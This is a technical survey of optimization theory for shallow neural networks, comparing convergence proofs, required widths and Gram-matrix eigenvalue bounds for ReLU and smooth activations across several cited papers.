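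The experiments suggest that training can reach zero error when the input dimension is only proportional to the number of examples, n. In 100 dimensions, the theorem covers on the order of 10 random examples, but a network with about 39 neurons almost always reached zero error on up to 2,900 and almost never on 3,100 or more. Near this threshold, the network had about 1.3 trained weights per example, so it was close to the limit of what it could fit. The threshold grew in proportion to the dimension when the width was fixed at 30 neurons, but more slowly than the width when the dimension was fixed at 30.

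### Exactly orthogonal inputs

Orthogonality allows a detailed analysis of training speed. Neurons with the wrong sign for an input soon switch off for it, and then the examples with positive labels and those with negative labels no longer affect each other. Dana and colleagues prove that, at a fixed width, the final decay rate lies between orders 1/n and 1/√n.

The decay rate depends on how many inputs share a neuron. Suppose a single neuron must fit k orthonormal inputs, each with label 1. Its weight vector is w = c(x₁ + … + xₖ), which has length c√k, and a perfect fit requires ac/m = 1. When the weights are large, a ≈ ‖w‖, so a² ≈ m√k. The rate formula then gives a decay rate of order √k/n. This is of order 1/n if each neuron fits one input, and 1/√n if each fits a fixed fraction of the inputs.

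Dana and colleagues conjecture that random initial weights typically lead to a rate of 1/√n, and results from 500 training runs with 1,000 to 2,000 orthogonal inputs were consistent with this. The rate starts at order 1/n and rises as the weights grow. For a special initialization in which each neuron is active on its own group of inputs, they prove that the loss falls in steps, one per group, starting with the groups that have larger labels. The relative width of these steps shrinks as 1/log n, so they sharpen slowly as n grows.

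Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, earlier proved a more precise result for orthonormal inputs and very small initial weights with |aⱼ| = ‖wⱼ‖. Gradient flow reaches zero training error, and as the initial scale tends to zero, the solution approaches a perfect fit with the smallest possible ‖θ‖. The neurons first turn towards a few directions while they are still tiny. One group then grows and fits all the labels of one sign. Training stalls near a saddle until another group fits the rest, and the final function can be represented with only two neurons.

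This result requires the network to start with one neuron suitable for all the positive labels and another suitable for all the negative ones. With 20 positive labels, a random neuron is suitable for all of them with probability 2⁻²¹, or about one in two million, so the width must grow exponentially with n. Boursier and colleagues expected narrower networks to reach zero error too, though not with the smallest weights. Their proof extends to nearly orthogonal inputs only if the inner products are about as small as the initial weights, which must be exponentially small in n.

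For less extreme data, Lai and colleagues show that the final weights are close to the smallest-norm solution but not equal to it. They study gradient descent with finite steps on one or two ReLU neurons, with fixed output weights and random inputs whose dimension d is at least of order n². If the inputs have unit variance in every direction, the distance to the smallest-norm solution is of order √(n/d).

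### Classification

Leaky ReLU removes the need for log n neurons, because its slope is never zero. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, train only the input weights, on labels ±1 with the logistic loss. If γ is the slope for negative z, their condition for unit-length inputs is

|xᵢ·xⱼ| ≤ γ³/(3n) whenever i ≠ j.

Gradient flow then drives the loss to zero from any initial weights and at any width, provided the network has output weights of both signs. Random inputs again need a dimension of order n², up to a logarithmic factor, but with a large constant. With γ = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, the inner products must be below 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, which takes about 10¹³ dimensions. As γ approaches zero, the condition approaches exact orthogonality, so the result is not useful for ReLU.

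Frei and colleagues also show that the trained network separates the classes with a hyperplane, even though it could represent far more complicated boundaries. A linear boundary helps if the classes are two clusters on opposite sides of the origin. On noisy XOR data, where no linear classifier beats chance, the network reaches zero training loss but misclassifies half of new examples.

Xu and Gu (2023), in *Benign overfitting of non-smooth neural networks beyond lazy training*, prove convergence for a plain ReLU network with width of order log n. Their inputs come from two random clusters in a dimension of at least order n² log n, and a small share of the labels may be wrong. Gradient descent brings the training loss below ε in order 1/ε steps, so the network eventually fits even the wrong labels. Its error on new data is still close to the best possible. As in the regression proof, the main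 difficulty is showing that enough neurons stay active for every example.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (Kou, Chen and Gu, 2023) shows that ReLU networks trained on nearly orthogonal data also end up simple, in the sense that the stable rank of the weight matrix stays below a constant. Stable rank measures how many directions the neurons effectively use.

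| Result | Activation and task | Inputs | Width | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boursier and colleagues | ReLU, regression | Orthonormal | Exponential in n for random weights | Zero training error, smallest weights in the limit |
| Dana and colleagues | ReLU, regression | Nearly orthogonal | Order log n | Zero training error |
| Frei and colleagues | Leaky ReLU, classification | Nearly orthogonal | Any, with both output signs | Training loss tends to zero, linear boundary |
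| Xu and Gu | ReLU, classification | Two clusters in high dimension | Order log n | Training loss tends to zero, low error on new data |

### Early alignment and a failure at every width

Strongly correlated inputs can make all the useful neurons point the same way before the network has learned anything. Boursier and Flammarion (2024) analyse this for small initial weights in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*. At first the output is almost zero, so each residual is about −yᵢ. A neuron with a positive output weight therefore turns towards the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the inputs that activate it. If the initial weights have scale s, neurons take time of order ln(1/s) to grow to a normal size, but the time they take to turn hardly depends on s. By the time they start to grow, nearly all of them point in one of a few directions or are inactive for every input.

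Their counterexample has three inputs in the plane, such as

x₁ = (−0.95, 1), x₂ = (0, 1), x₃ = (0.95, 1),

with labels 1, 0.1 and 1. The second coordinate acts as a bias term. Writing u for the first coordinate, the two-neuron network σ(u + 0.05) + σ(−u + 0.05) fits all three labels exactly. But every pair of inputs has a positive inner product, and the sum of yᵢxᵢ is (0, 2.1). All neurons with positive output weights turn towards (0, 1), unless they started dead. They are then on for all three inputs and together act as a single linear function. The best linear fit is the constant 0.7, and training converges to it. The summed loss is ½(0.3² + 0.6² + 0.3²) = 0.27.

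To improve on this fit, the network needs a neuron with a positive output weight that is on for x₁ but off for x₃, or the reverse. A wide network starts with many such neurons, but early alignment rotates them until none has this activation pattern. A neuron with a negative output weight could help only by lowering the output at x₂. But any neuron that is on for x₂ is also on for x₁ or x₃, where the output is already too low, so the fit never improves overall.

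Boursier and Flammarion prove that gradient flow ends at the least-squares fit for every width, provided the initial scale is below a threshold that depends only on the data. Adding neurons does not help, even in the infinite-width limit. The result also holds for a region of similar data sets. The inputs are far from nearly orthogonal, because the condition of Dana and colleagues would require ‖XᵀX − D‖ to be below 0.06, and x₁·x₂ alone is 1.

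The theorem assumes dominant output weights. This condition helps training succeed on nearly orthogonal inputs, but it hinders training on these three points. Without it, some output weights change sign early on, which restores the missing neurons, and training reaches zero error. Boursier and Flammarion found another data set on which training failed even without dominant output weights. Larger initial weights can also avoid the failure, but they move training towards the lazy regime.

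### When failing to fit is useful

The same mechanism can stop a network from fitting noise. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) considers labels that are a linear function of the input plus noise. If n is at least of order d³ log d and the initial weights are small, then with high probability a network of any width converges to almost the ordinary least-squares fit. The training error stays positive, but predictions on new data are nearly optimal. The proof requires, among other conditions, a symmetric input distribution that avoids the region where the linear function is close to zero.

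The gap between the theorems is wide. In 100 dimensions, ignoring constants, Dana and colleagues prove a perfect fit for about 10 random examples, while the failure theorem applies only from about 5 million examples.

Boursier and Flammarion trained networks of 10,000 neurons from tiny initial weights on Gaussian inputs in five dimensions. The networks fitted every label when the sample was small but stopped doing so at about 3,000 examples, even though they had 20 trained weights per example. With 5,000 examples, 91% of the neurons lay close to the direction of the least-squares solution or its opposite, compared with 31% with 500 examples.

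In the experiments, networks stopped fitting the labels once the sample was large, even when GELU replaced ReLU. In theory, an infinitely wide network with a smooth activation like GELU keeps neurons pointing in every direction throughout training, but the networks in the experiments were finite.

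## Do smooth activations need fewer neurons on the same data?

Most existing proofs require fewer neurons for smooth activations than for ReLU on the same data. For 10,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi require on the order of 10⁵ neurons with softplus and 10⁷ with ReLU. Smoothness lowers the required width but doesn't relax their assumption about the inputs, which is the same for both activations. The difference in width may come mostly from the proofs, since a later ReLU proof requires fewer neurons than their softplus theorem, and in their experiments both activations could fit the data with about the same number.

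### Two theorems with the same data condition

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi train only the input weights of a two-layer network, starting from standard Gaussian values. The inputs have norm 1 and the labels are arbitrary. Half the output weights are positive and half are negative, all of size ‖y‖/√(mn), where y is the vector of labels. For labels ±1, this size is 1/√m, the same scaling as in the proof by Du and colleagues.

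Each input x has d² products of two of its coordinates. Let ν be the least singular value of the matrix whose n rows list these products, one row per input. Both theorems require the data to satisfy ν > 0, which means that no row is a linear combination of the others. The inner product of rows i and j is (xᵢ·xⱼ)², so ν² is the smallest eigenvalue of the n × n matrix with these entries.

This condition is stricter than requiring that no two inputs are parallel. Two parallel inputs of length 1 have the same list, so ν is zero. ν is also zero whenever n exceeds d(d+1)/2, because only that many of the products are distinct. In the plane, any four inputs violate the condition, however far apart they are. In 1,000 dimensions, the limit is 500,500 inputs. If n is at most a small constant times d², random inputs on the sphere have ν above a positive constant with high probability.

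The products come from a comparison with the activation z²/2. Its slope is z, and its infinite-width Gram matrix has exactly the entries (xᵢ·xⱼ)². For other activations, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi show that the smallest eigenvalue λ of the infinite-width matrix satisfies

λ ≥ c²ν², with c = E[gσ′(g)] and g a standard normal variable.

The value of c is about 0.21 for softplus and 0.40 for ReLU. It is zero for tanh and the sigmoid, because their slopes are the same at g and −g, so this bound is useless for them. A more general version of the bound uses products of three or more coordinates, and the three-coordinate version works for both tanh and the sigmoid.

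Quadratic activations need very few neurons. *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation* (2018) shows that local search can find a global minimum once the width exceeds d or the square root of n (100 neurons for 10,000 examples). The proof uses smoothed analysis, which adds a small random perturbation to the problem. However, such a network can only compute quadratic functions of the input, so it cannot fit arbitrary labels when ν = 0.

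### The required widths

The theorems become easier to compare when written in terms of λ and ‖X‖, the largest factor by which the matrix of inputs can stretch a vector. Up to constants, the width must be at least

n‖X‖²/λ² for a smooth activation, and n‖X‖⁶/λ⁴ for ReLU.

For inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere, with n between d and a constant times d², λ stays above a constant and ‖X‖² is about n/d. The smooth condition, which Oymak and Soltanolkotabi state for softplus, then becomes m ≥ n²/d, or √(md) ≥ n. The ReLU condition becomes m ≥ n⁴/d³, or √(md) ≥ n²/d. With n = 10,000, d = 1,000 and all constants set to 1, the two conditions require the widths of 10⁵ and 10⁷ given above.

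Both theorems guarantee that the training error falls to zero at the same rate. Each step multiplies the error by at most 1 − cd/n for some constant c, so reaching a relative error of ε takes on the order of (n/d) log(1/ε) steps. The weights move a total distance of order √n, which is 100 in this example. The initial weights of the softplus network have norm about √(md) = 10,000, so training changes them by about 1%, which places both results in the lazy regime.

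Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also have a theorem for inputs that are merely δ-separated, but only for ReLU. It requires a width of order

n⁹‖X‖⁶/δ⁴,

which is 10³⁹/δ⁴ for the same n and d if ‖X‖² is again about n/d. Nearly all of the increase comes from the lower bound on λ. They use λ ≥ δ/(100n²), and raising this to the fourth power adds a factor of n⁸. The power-series bound from the section on very wide networks, λ ≥ 0.045δ/√ln(2n), would reduce 10³⁹ to about 2 × 10¹⁴. There is no matching theorem for smooth activations, whose smallest eigenvalue can be much smaller than the ReLU's when inputs are close together in low dimension.

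### Why the ReLU proof needs more neurons

Both proofs track how J, the matrix of output gradients, changes during training. The smallest singular value of J starts at about √λ, and the weights need to move a distance of order √(n/λ) to fit labels of ±1. Training succeeds if J changes by less than a fixed fraction of √λ over that distance.

The row of J for an input x depends on the weights only through the slopes σ′(wⱼ·x), one for each neuron. With output weights of size 1/√m, the change in J is at most

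(‖X‖/√m) × (the largest change in the vector of slopes for any input).

Suppose the second derivative of the activation is at most M. If the weights move a total distance R, the vector of slopes for any input changes by at most MR, wherever the weights started.

For ReLU, a slope changes only when a neuron switches on or off, and then it changes by 1. If S neurons switch for an input, the vector of slopes changes by √S, so the proof has to count switches. At the start, the m values wⱼ·x for an input are independent standard normal variables, and the j-th closest to zero is about 1.25j/m away from it. The cheapest way to switch S neurons is to push the S closest ones just across zero. This takes a movement R with

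R² ≈ (1.25/m)² (1² + 2² + … + S²) ≈ 0.52 S³/m².

A movement of R can therefore switch up to about 1.24(mR)^(2/3) neurons. The table compares the two activations for a network with a million neurons. In this network, the vector of ReLU slopes has a length of about 707 at the start.

| Total movement R | Most neurons that can switch | Largest change in ReLU slopes | Largest change in softplus slopes |
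|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58,000 | 240 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 12,000 | 111 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2,700 | 52 | 0.025 |

Moving the weights a tenth as far reduces the change in J tenfold for softplus, but only about 2.2-fold for ReLU. Setting R = √(n/λ) and requiring the change in J to stay below √λ gives the two widths above. For softplus, the condition ‖X‖R/√m < √λ gives m > n‖X‖²/λ². For ReLU, (mR)^(1/3) replaces R in this condition, which gives m > n‖X‖⁶/λ⁴.

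The count for ReLU assumes the worst case, in which all the movement goes into the neurons closest to switching for one input. If a movement of 10 were spread evenly over a million neurons, each would move by 0.01 and at most about 8,000 would switch on average, instead of 58,000. For random inputs, Razborov's tighter count of switches reduces the width required for ReLU to about 10⁴ in this example, a tenth of what the softplus theorem requires. With this count, the ReLU bound is smaller than the softplus bound whenever n lies between d and d^(3/2). The advantage of smooth activations in the matched theorems therefore comes at least partly from how tightly each proof bounds the change in J.

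### What happens in experiments

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi trained softplus and ReLU networks on n = 100 and n = 200 random inputs with random labels. They varied both the width m and the input dimension d up to 25, ran each combination ten times, and counted a run as successful if the relative error fell below 0.25% within 15,000 steps. The boundary between failure and success closely followed the line md = n, so networks could fit the data once they had slightly more trained weights than examples. For 100 examples in 20 dimensions, this is a little over 5 neurons. With constants set to 1, the theorems require 500 for softplus and 12,500 for ReLU.

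The experiment shows no sign that ReLU needs many more neurons, but it covers only small problems with random inputs. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi note that the results could differ on other data.

A simpler calculation also shows that the theorems are loose. If the random input weights stay fixed and only the output weights are trained, fitting the labels is a linear least-squares problem. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove that this problem has an exact solution once the width exceeds n by a logarithmic factor, provided a smallest eigenvalue of the hidden-layer outputs is bounded below. This holds for both kinds of activation. When n is larger than d, the widths in their main theorems also exceed n. The network then already has enough neurons to fit the data without training the input weights, so the difficulty is proving that training them works.

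### The PL inequality in wide smooth networks

For a smooth activation, the argument can also be stated in terms of the second derivatives of the network's output. In the two-layer network above, the second derivatives with respect to the weights of neuron j form the matrix aⱼσ″(wⱼ·x)xxᵀ, and there are no cross terms between neurons. For an input of length 1 and output weights ±1/√m, this matrix stretches a vector by a factor of at most M/√m. As the network gets wider, the second derivatives tend to zero while the gradient keeps roughly the same length, so the output becomes nearly linear in the weights. Liu, Zhu and Belkin characterised the stability of the Gram matrix this way. The argument doesn't apply directly to ReLU, because σ″ is undefined where a neuron switches on or off.

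*Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) shows that wide networks satisfy PL\*, a version of the PL inequality in which the lowest loss is zero and the inequality holds only in part of the weight space. If PL\* holds in a large enough region around the initial weights, that region contains a perfect fit and gradient descent finds it.

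The PL inequality is better suited to this problem than convexity, which fails even close to a perfect fit. *Fit without fear* (2021) explains that the perfect fits of an over-parameterised network usually form a curved surface. The smallest example is the model f = aw with one label, 1. Its perfect fits lie on the curve aw = 1, and halfway between two points on the same branch of this curve the loss is positive, so the loss isn't convex. But with L = ½(aw − 1)²,

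½‖∇L‖² = (a² + w²)L,

and a² + w² is at least 2 on the curve. The PL inequality therefore holds near every perfect fit, though it fails at a = w = 0.

The inputs still matter, because the PL constant again depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix.

### Training both layers with fewer neurons

Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues (2021), in *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks*, train both layers and reduce the required width to order n^(3/2)/d, up to logarithmic factors. They again prove that training error converges to zero exponentially. For n = 10,000 and d = 100, this gives 10⁴ neurons, compared with 10⁶ from Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's softplus formula.

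Their proof also compares two distances. The gradients with respect to the output weights are just the outputs of the hidden neurons. When the input weights start as standard Gaussians, these give J a least singular value of order √m and a largest one of order √(mn). J changes by at most order √(n/d) per unit of movement, so its least singular value stays large over a distance of order √m/√(n/d) = √(md/n). The initial squared error is of order n/d, and the proof bounds the length of the path by

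√(mn)/m × √(n/d) = n/√(md).

The path is short enough if md is at least of order n^(3/2).

The initial error is small partly because Song and colleagues scale the labels so that their squares add up to at most 1. For 10,000 labels of equal size, each can be at most 0.01. With labels ±1, the initial squared error would be of order n, and the same calculation would give a width of n^(3/2)/√d, or 10⁵ in the example. Song and colleagues also assume that the output weights stay bounded throughout training. They suggest enforcing this with a projection step, which would change the algorithm.

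The data condition extends the one used by Oymak and Soltanolkotabi to products of t coordinates, where the number of examples n is of order dᵗ for inputs of dimension d. The inputs have length 1, and the smallest singular value of the matrix of these products must be positive. A larger t allows more examples in the same dimension, but identical or opposite inputs still violate the condition. The argument also requires the width m to be at least n, because the hidden-layer outputs of m neurons span at most m dimensions.

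### Linear width without random inputs

Banerjee, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Tangent Kernel at Initialization*, study deep smooth networks whose hidden layers all have the same width. They assume no distribution for the inputs and show that, for a fixed number of layers, a width of order n is enough, up to logarithmic factors, for

(smallest eigenvalue of the initial Gram matrix) ≥ cλ₁,

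where c is a positive constant. Here λ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue of the n by n matrix with entries E[σ(g·xᵢ/√d)σ(g·xⱼ/√d)], averaged over Gaussian g. The inputs must have length √d, and the activation must satisfy σ(0) = 0, which softplus and the sigmoid do only after subtracting a constant.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that λ₁ is positive, and two identical inputs make it zero. Banerjee and colleagues note that λ₁ is positive if the inputs are linearly independent or meet a separation condition of the kind used for very wide ReLU networks. They don't assume random inputs, but the inputs must still be sufficiently different for the bound to be useful.

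This result doesn't show an advantage over ReLU either. Earlier work had already proved linear width for the initial matrix of ReLU networks, whereas the previous bound for smooth activations without random inputs was of order n². ReLU is easier to analyse here because scaling its input by a positive number scales its output by the same number, so changes in the length of the hidden activations pass through each layer in a simple way.

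The theorem also covers only the initial weights. A proof that training converges would also have to show that the eigenvalue stays positive as the weights move. Banerjee and colleagues cite an earlier theorem for smooth activations that does this with a width of order n⁴. They also note that smaller initial weights help convergence by reducing the second derivatives of the output, but can make the lower bound on the eigenvalue exponentially smaller.

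### Any width, if the inputs are linearly independent

*Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks* (Chatterjee, 2022) proves that gradient descent can train a smooth network of any fixed width and depth to zero training error, even with one neuron per layer, if the inputs are linearly independent. The labels can be arbitrary. Linear independence requires at least as many input dimensions as examples, so 10,000 examples need at least 10,000 dimensions. However, the inputs can be strongly correlated, which the near-orthogonality condition of Dana and colleagues rules out.

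The proof uses a local form of the PL inequality. Suppose that ‖∇L‖² ≥ αL everywhere within distance r of the initial weights θ₀, and that

4L(θ₀) < r²α.

Under gradient flow, √L falls by at least √α/2 for each unit of distance the weights travel. The weights therefore travel at most 2√(L(θ₀)/α), which is less than r, so they never leave the region and the loss converges to zero.

Chatterjee chooses the initial weights to satisfy this condition. For a single neuron f(x) = aσ(u·x), the input weights u start at zero and the output weight a starts large. If σ(0) = 0, the initial output is zero for every input, so the initial loss doesn't depend on a. But the gradient of the output with respect to u is aσ′(0)x, so α grows in proportion to a², and a large enough a meets the condition. The neuron can then fit the labels with a very small u, for which σ is nearly linear. A linear function can fit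 any labels when the inputs are linearly independent.

In deeper networks, the weights between hidden layers start positive so that contributions along different paths cannot cancel. The activation must be twice continuously differentiable and strictly increasing. Tanh qualifies, as do softplus and the sigmoid after subtracting a constant, but ReLU, GELU and SiLU do not. By contrast, the single ReLU neuron studied by Yehudai and Shamir fails on orthogonal inputs with high probability, although their result assumes random initial weights.

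For Gaussian initial weights, Chatterjee proves only that training succeeds with positive probability, and only for activations whose slope stays between two positive constants. The proof requires every weight after the first layer to fall between 2M and 3M for some sufficiently large M. A Gaussian weight falls in that range with probability below 0.1. A network with two hidden layers of five neurons each has 30 such weights, so the guaranteed probability is below 10⁻³⁰. In experiments with networks of this size, the special initial weights led to steady exponential convergence, but standard Gaussian weights did not consistently reach zero error.

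| Result | Activation | Condition on the inputs | Width | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | Softplus | Random on the sphere, n at most of order d² | Order n²/d | Zero training error |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | ReLU | Random on the sphere, n at most of order d² | Order n⁴/d³ | Zero training error |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | ReLU | δ-separated | Order n⁹‖X‖⁶/δ⁴ | Zero training error |
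| Song and colleagues | Smooth | Independent lists of t-fold products, n of order dᵗ | Order n^(3/2)/d | Zero training error |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Smooth | λ₁ > 0 | Order n | Positive smallest eigenvalue at the start |
| Chatterjee | Smooth, strictly increasing | Linearly independent | Any | Zero training error from special initial weights |

*The widths of Song and colleagues and of Banerjee and colleagues omit logarithmic factors.*

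### Newton's method

Changing the training method can remove the slow convergence caused by a small eigenvalue, but the inputs must still differ from one another. Newton's method uses second derivatives of the loss to choose each step, so a smooth activation is a natural assumption. *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (Riedl, Spiliopoulos and Sirignano, 2026) analyses a regularised version for two-layer networks with bounded smooth activations such as tanh and the sigmoid.

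In the infinite-width limit, Newton's method replaces each eigenvalue μ of the Gram matrix by μ/(γ + μ), where γ > 0 is the regularisation strength. With a step size of 1, each step multiplies the corresponding part of the error by γ/(γ + μ). For the eigenvalues 0.982 and 0.018 from the earlier example of two nearby inputs, with γ = 0.001, the slower part shrinks to about 5% of its size at each step, so three steps reduce it by more than a factor of 1,000. Gradient flow needed about 377 units of time to reduce it by a factor of 1,000. As γ tends to zero, a single Newton step is enough.

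However, if an eigenvalue is exactly zero, μ/(γ + μ) is zero and that part of the error never shrinks. Riedl and colleagues therefore assume that all inputs are non-zero and that no two are collinear. This assumption is stricter than a perfect fit requires, because their network has bias terms and can give x and 2x different labels.

Their exponential convergence to zero training error holds in the infinite-width limit. For a network with N neurons and a fixed number of steps, the error bound has an extra term that shrinks no faster than N^(−1/4), so halving that term takes at least 16 times as many neurons. The bound tends to zero only if the width grows with the number of steps.

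## When do smooth activations ask more of the data?

In the lazy regime, tanh and SiLU can train far more slowly than ReLU when inputs lie close together or span few dimensions. Panigrahi and colleagues showed this by comparing the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix across activations. The jump in ReLU's slope keeps this eigenvalue fairly large even if all the inputs lie in a plane. With tanh, the eigenvalue can be so small that the time needed to fit some labels grows faster than any polynomial in the number of examples.

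### Two nearby inputs

Take two unit-length inputs x and x′ at a small angle θ, and train only the input weights of a very wide network. The smallest eigenvalue λ of the limiting matrix is then half the average squared distance between the gradients of a neuron's output at the two inputs:

λ = ½ E‖σ′(w·x)x − σ′(w·x′)x′‖²,

where w is Gaussian. Let e be the unit vector perpendicular to x for which x′ = cos θ x + sin θ e. The products z = w·x and g = w·e are independent standard normal variables. For small θ, x′ ≈ x + θe and w·x′ ≈ z + θg. If σ has a bounded second derivative, the slope changes by about θgσ″(z), and the two gradients differ by about

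θ(gσ″(z)x + σ′(z)e).

Since x and e are perpendicular and g² averages 1,

λ ≈ ½θ²(E[σ′(z)²] + E[σ″(z)²]).

For tanh, the two averages are 0.464 and 0.300, so λ ≈ 0.38θ². For ReLU, λ is about θ/(2π), as the section on very wide networks showed.

With ReLU, only a fraction θ/π of the neurons change slope between the two inputs, each by 1, so the mean squared change is of order θ. With tanh, every neuron's slope changes by order θ, so the mean squared change is of order θ². The table shows how long gradient flow takes to reduce the difference between the two residuals by a factor of 1,000.

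| Angle θ | λ, ReLU | λ, tanh | Time, ReLU | Time, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.0038 | 377 | 1,800 |
| 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0.000038 | 4,300 | 180,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.00016 | 0.00000038 | 43,000 | 18 million |

*ReLU soothes the NTK condition number and accelerates optimization* (Liu and Hui, 2023) describes the same effect in terms of angles. It proves that λ is at most of order φ², where φ is the smallest angle between the gradients at two inputs. In a linear network φ equals θ, but with ReLU φ is larger than θ when θ is small. In the example with θ = 0.1, φ is about 0.27 for ReLU and 0.13 for tanh.

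### Polynomial activations in few dimensions

With more inputs, the gap between the activations can be much larger. The extreme case is a linear activation, σ(z) = z. Its slope is always 1, so the gradient at x is x, and the Gram matrix is singular whenever there are more inputs than dimensions.

Panigrahi and colleagues extend this to polynomial activations of any degree p. The gradient σ′(w·x)x is then a vector of polynomials in the coordinates of x, with degrees from 1 to p. Suppose the inputs span d′ dimensions. There are C(d′ + p, p) − 1 different products of coordinates with these degrees, where C is the binomial coefficient. If n is larger than this number, some weights ζ₁, …, ζₙ, not all zero, make the weighted sum of every such product over the inputs equal to zero. Then

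ζ₁σ′(w·x₁)x₁ + … + ζₙσ′(w·xₙ)xₙ = 0

for every w, and the matrix is singular at any width.

For inputs in a plane, an activation of degree 5 has 20 such products, so the matrix is singular for any 21 inputs, however well separated. In 1,000 dimensions there are more than 8 × 10¹² products, and no realistic data set has that many inputs.

### From polynomials to tanh

Because tanh is not a polynomial, an earlier theorem that Panigrahi and colleagues quote guarantees λ > 0 whenever no two inputs are parallel. But a polynomial can approximate the slope of tanh very closely. The weights ζ that cancel the polynomial leave only the approximation error, so λ is at most n times the mean square of that error.

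The error depends on the Hermite coefficients of the slope. The Hermite polynomials h₀, h₁, h₂, … have degrees 0, 1, 2, …, and for a standard normal z the average of hⱼ(z)hₖ(z) is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. Write the slope as

σ′ = c₀h₀ + c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + …

The best approximation of degree p drops all terms of degree above p, and its mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients of the dropped terms.

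ReLU's slope is a step function, whose non-zero coefficients shrink only as p^(−0.75). The coefficients of tanh's slope are at most of order exp(−π√p/4). The proof of this bound uses the fact that tanh, unlike a step function, extends to complex numbers with no singularity closer than π/2 to the real line.

In d′ dimensions, n inputs allow ζ to cancel polynomials of degree up to about n^(1/d′). Substituting this degree for p gives the main negative theorem. If d′ is at most of order (log n)^0.75, then with high probability over the initial weights

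λ ≤ exp(−Ω(n^(1/(2d′)))),

where Ω(…) means at least a constant times the expression in brackets. All but about n/d′ of the eigenvalues satisfy the same bound, even though the average eigenvalue stays above a constant. Panigrahi and colleagues prove the same result for SiLU and outline how to extend it to other activations with accurate polynomial approximations.

The condition on d′ is restrictive. For n = 10,000, (log n)^0.75 is about 5, while n^(1/(2d′)) is 10 in two dimensions, 2.5 in five and 1.6 in ten, so the bound is of little use beyond a few dimensions.

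The Hermite coefficients also explain the result directly. For unit-length inputs with inner product ρ, the corresponding entry of the limiting matrix is

c₀²ρ + c₁²ρ² + c₂²ρ³ + …

The matrix with entries ρᵏ has rank at most the number of products of k coordinates. In low dimensions, the low powers therefore cannot span all n directions, so high powers must span the rest, and for tanh the coefficients of those high powers are tiny.

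Murray, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion*, derive a similar series for networks that train all layers. For a network with one hidden layer, the first six coefficients make up 95.4% of the total for ReLU, 99.1% for tanh and 99.997% for the sigmoid. They also bound the n-th eigenvalue for arbitrary unit-length inputs. For tanh, their bound has the same exponent n^(1/(2d′)), up to constants. The bound weakens as the dimension grows, which they consider a shortcoming.

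### A kink in a higher derivative

A Lipschitz slope does not by itself cause such tiny eigenvalues. ELU, which equals z for positive z and e^z − 1 for negative z, has a Lipschitz slope, but its second derivative jumps at zero. For two nearby inputs its eigenvalue is of order θ², like that of tanh. But for any number of inputs in any dimension, Panigrahi and colleagues prove that λ is at least of order

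δ³/(n⁸ log n),

where δ is the smallest sine of the angle between two inputs. This is small, but only polynomially small. For leaky ReLU and other activations whose slope itself jumps, the same method gives δ/n³.

*Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2025) shows how the eigenvalues depend on which of the activation's derivatives is the first to jump at zero. It considers infinitely wide networks with bias terms and inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions. Each eigenvalue then belongs to a frequency l, which measures how rapidly its pattern of labels varies over the sphere.

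| Activation | First derivative that jumps | Eigenvalue at frequency l |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | First | Order l^(−d) |
| ELU, max(0, z)² | Second | Order l^(−d−2) |
| max(0, z)³ | Third | Order l^(−d−4) |
| tanh, sigmoid, softplus, GELU, SiLU | None | Smaller than any power of 1/l |

With n evenly spaced inputs on a circle, frequencies up to about n/2 are distinguishable. Each eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is about n times the corresponding value in the table, so the smallest is of order 1/n for ReLU and 1/n³ for ELU. Since δ is of order 1/n here, these values match the factors δ and δ³ in the bounds above.

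Activations like ELU are therefore a useful compromise for theory. Holzmüller and Schölpple point out that analyses of gradient flow often need a continuous derivative, which these activations provide while keeping the eigenvalues well understood.

Other work finds the same pattern when only the output weights are trained. In one dimension, *Why Shallow Networks Struggle to Approximate and Learn High Frequencies* (2023) reports that the eigenvalues decay polynomially for ReLU and exponentially for analytic activations such as tanh. *What Can One Expect When Solving PDEs Using Shallow Neural Networks?* (2025) compares powers of the ReLU and finds that each increase of 1 in the power makes the k-th eigenvalue decay faster by another factor of k².

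### When smooth activations do well

The problem largely disappears when the data robustly span many dimensions. If nearly all the points lie in a plane and only a few outliers span the other dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue can still be tiny. To rule this out, Panigrahi and colleagues assume smoothed data. They start with arbitrary inputs, add a little Gaussian noise (of order δ/√n in each coordinate) within the space the inputs span, and rescale the results to length 1.

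If such data span at least n^γ dimensions for some constant γ > 0, tanh has with high probability a smallest eigenvalue of at least roughly

δ^(2/γ)/n^(3/γ),

provided the network is wide enough. This is polynomial in n, but for γ = ½ and n = 10,000 it is only 10⁻²⁴δ⁴. If the data span only about log n dimensions, the guarantee is weaker still, with an exponent that grows with log n.

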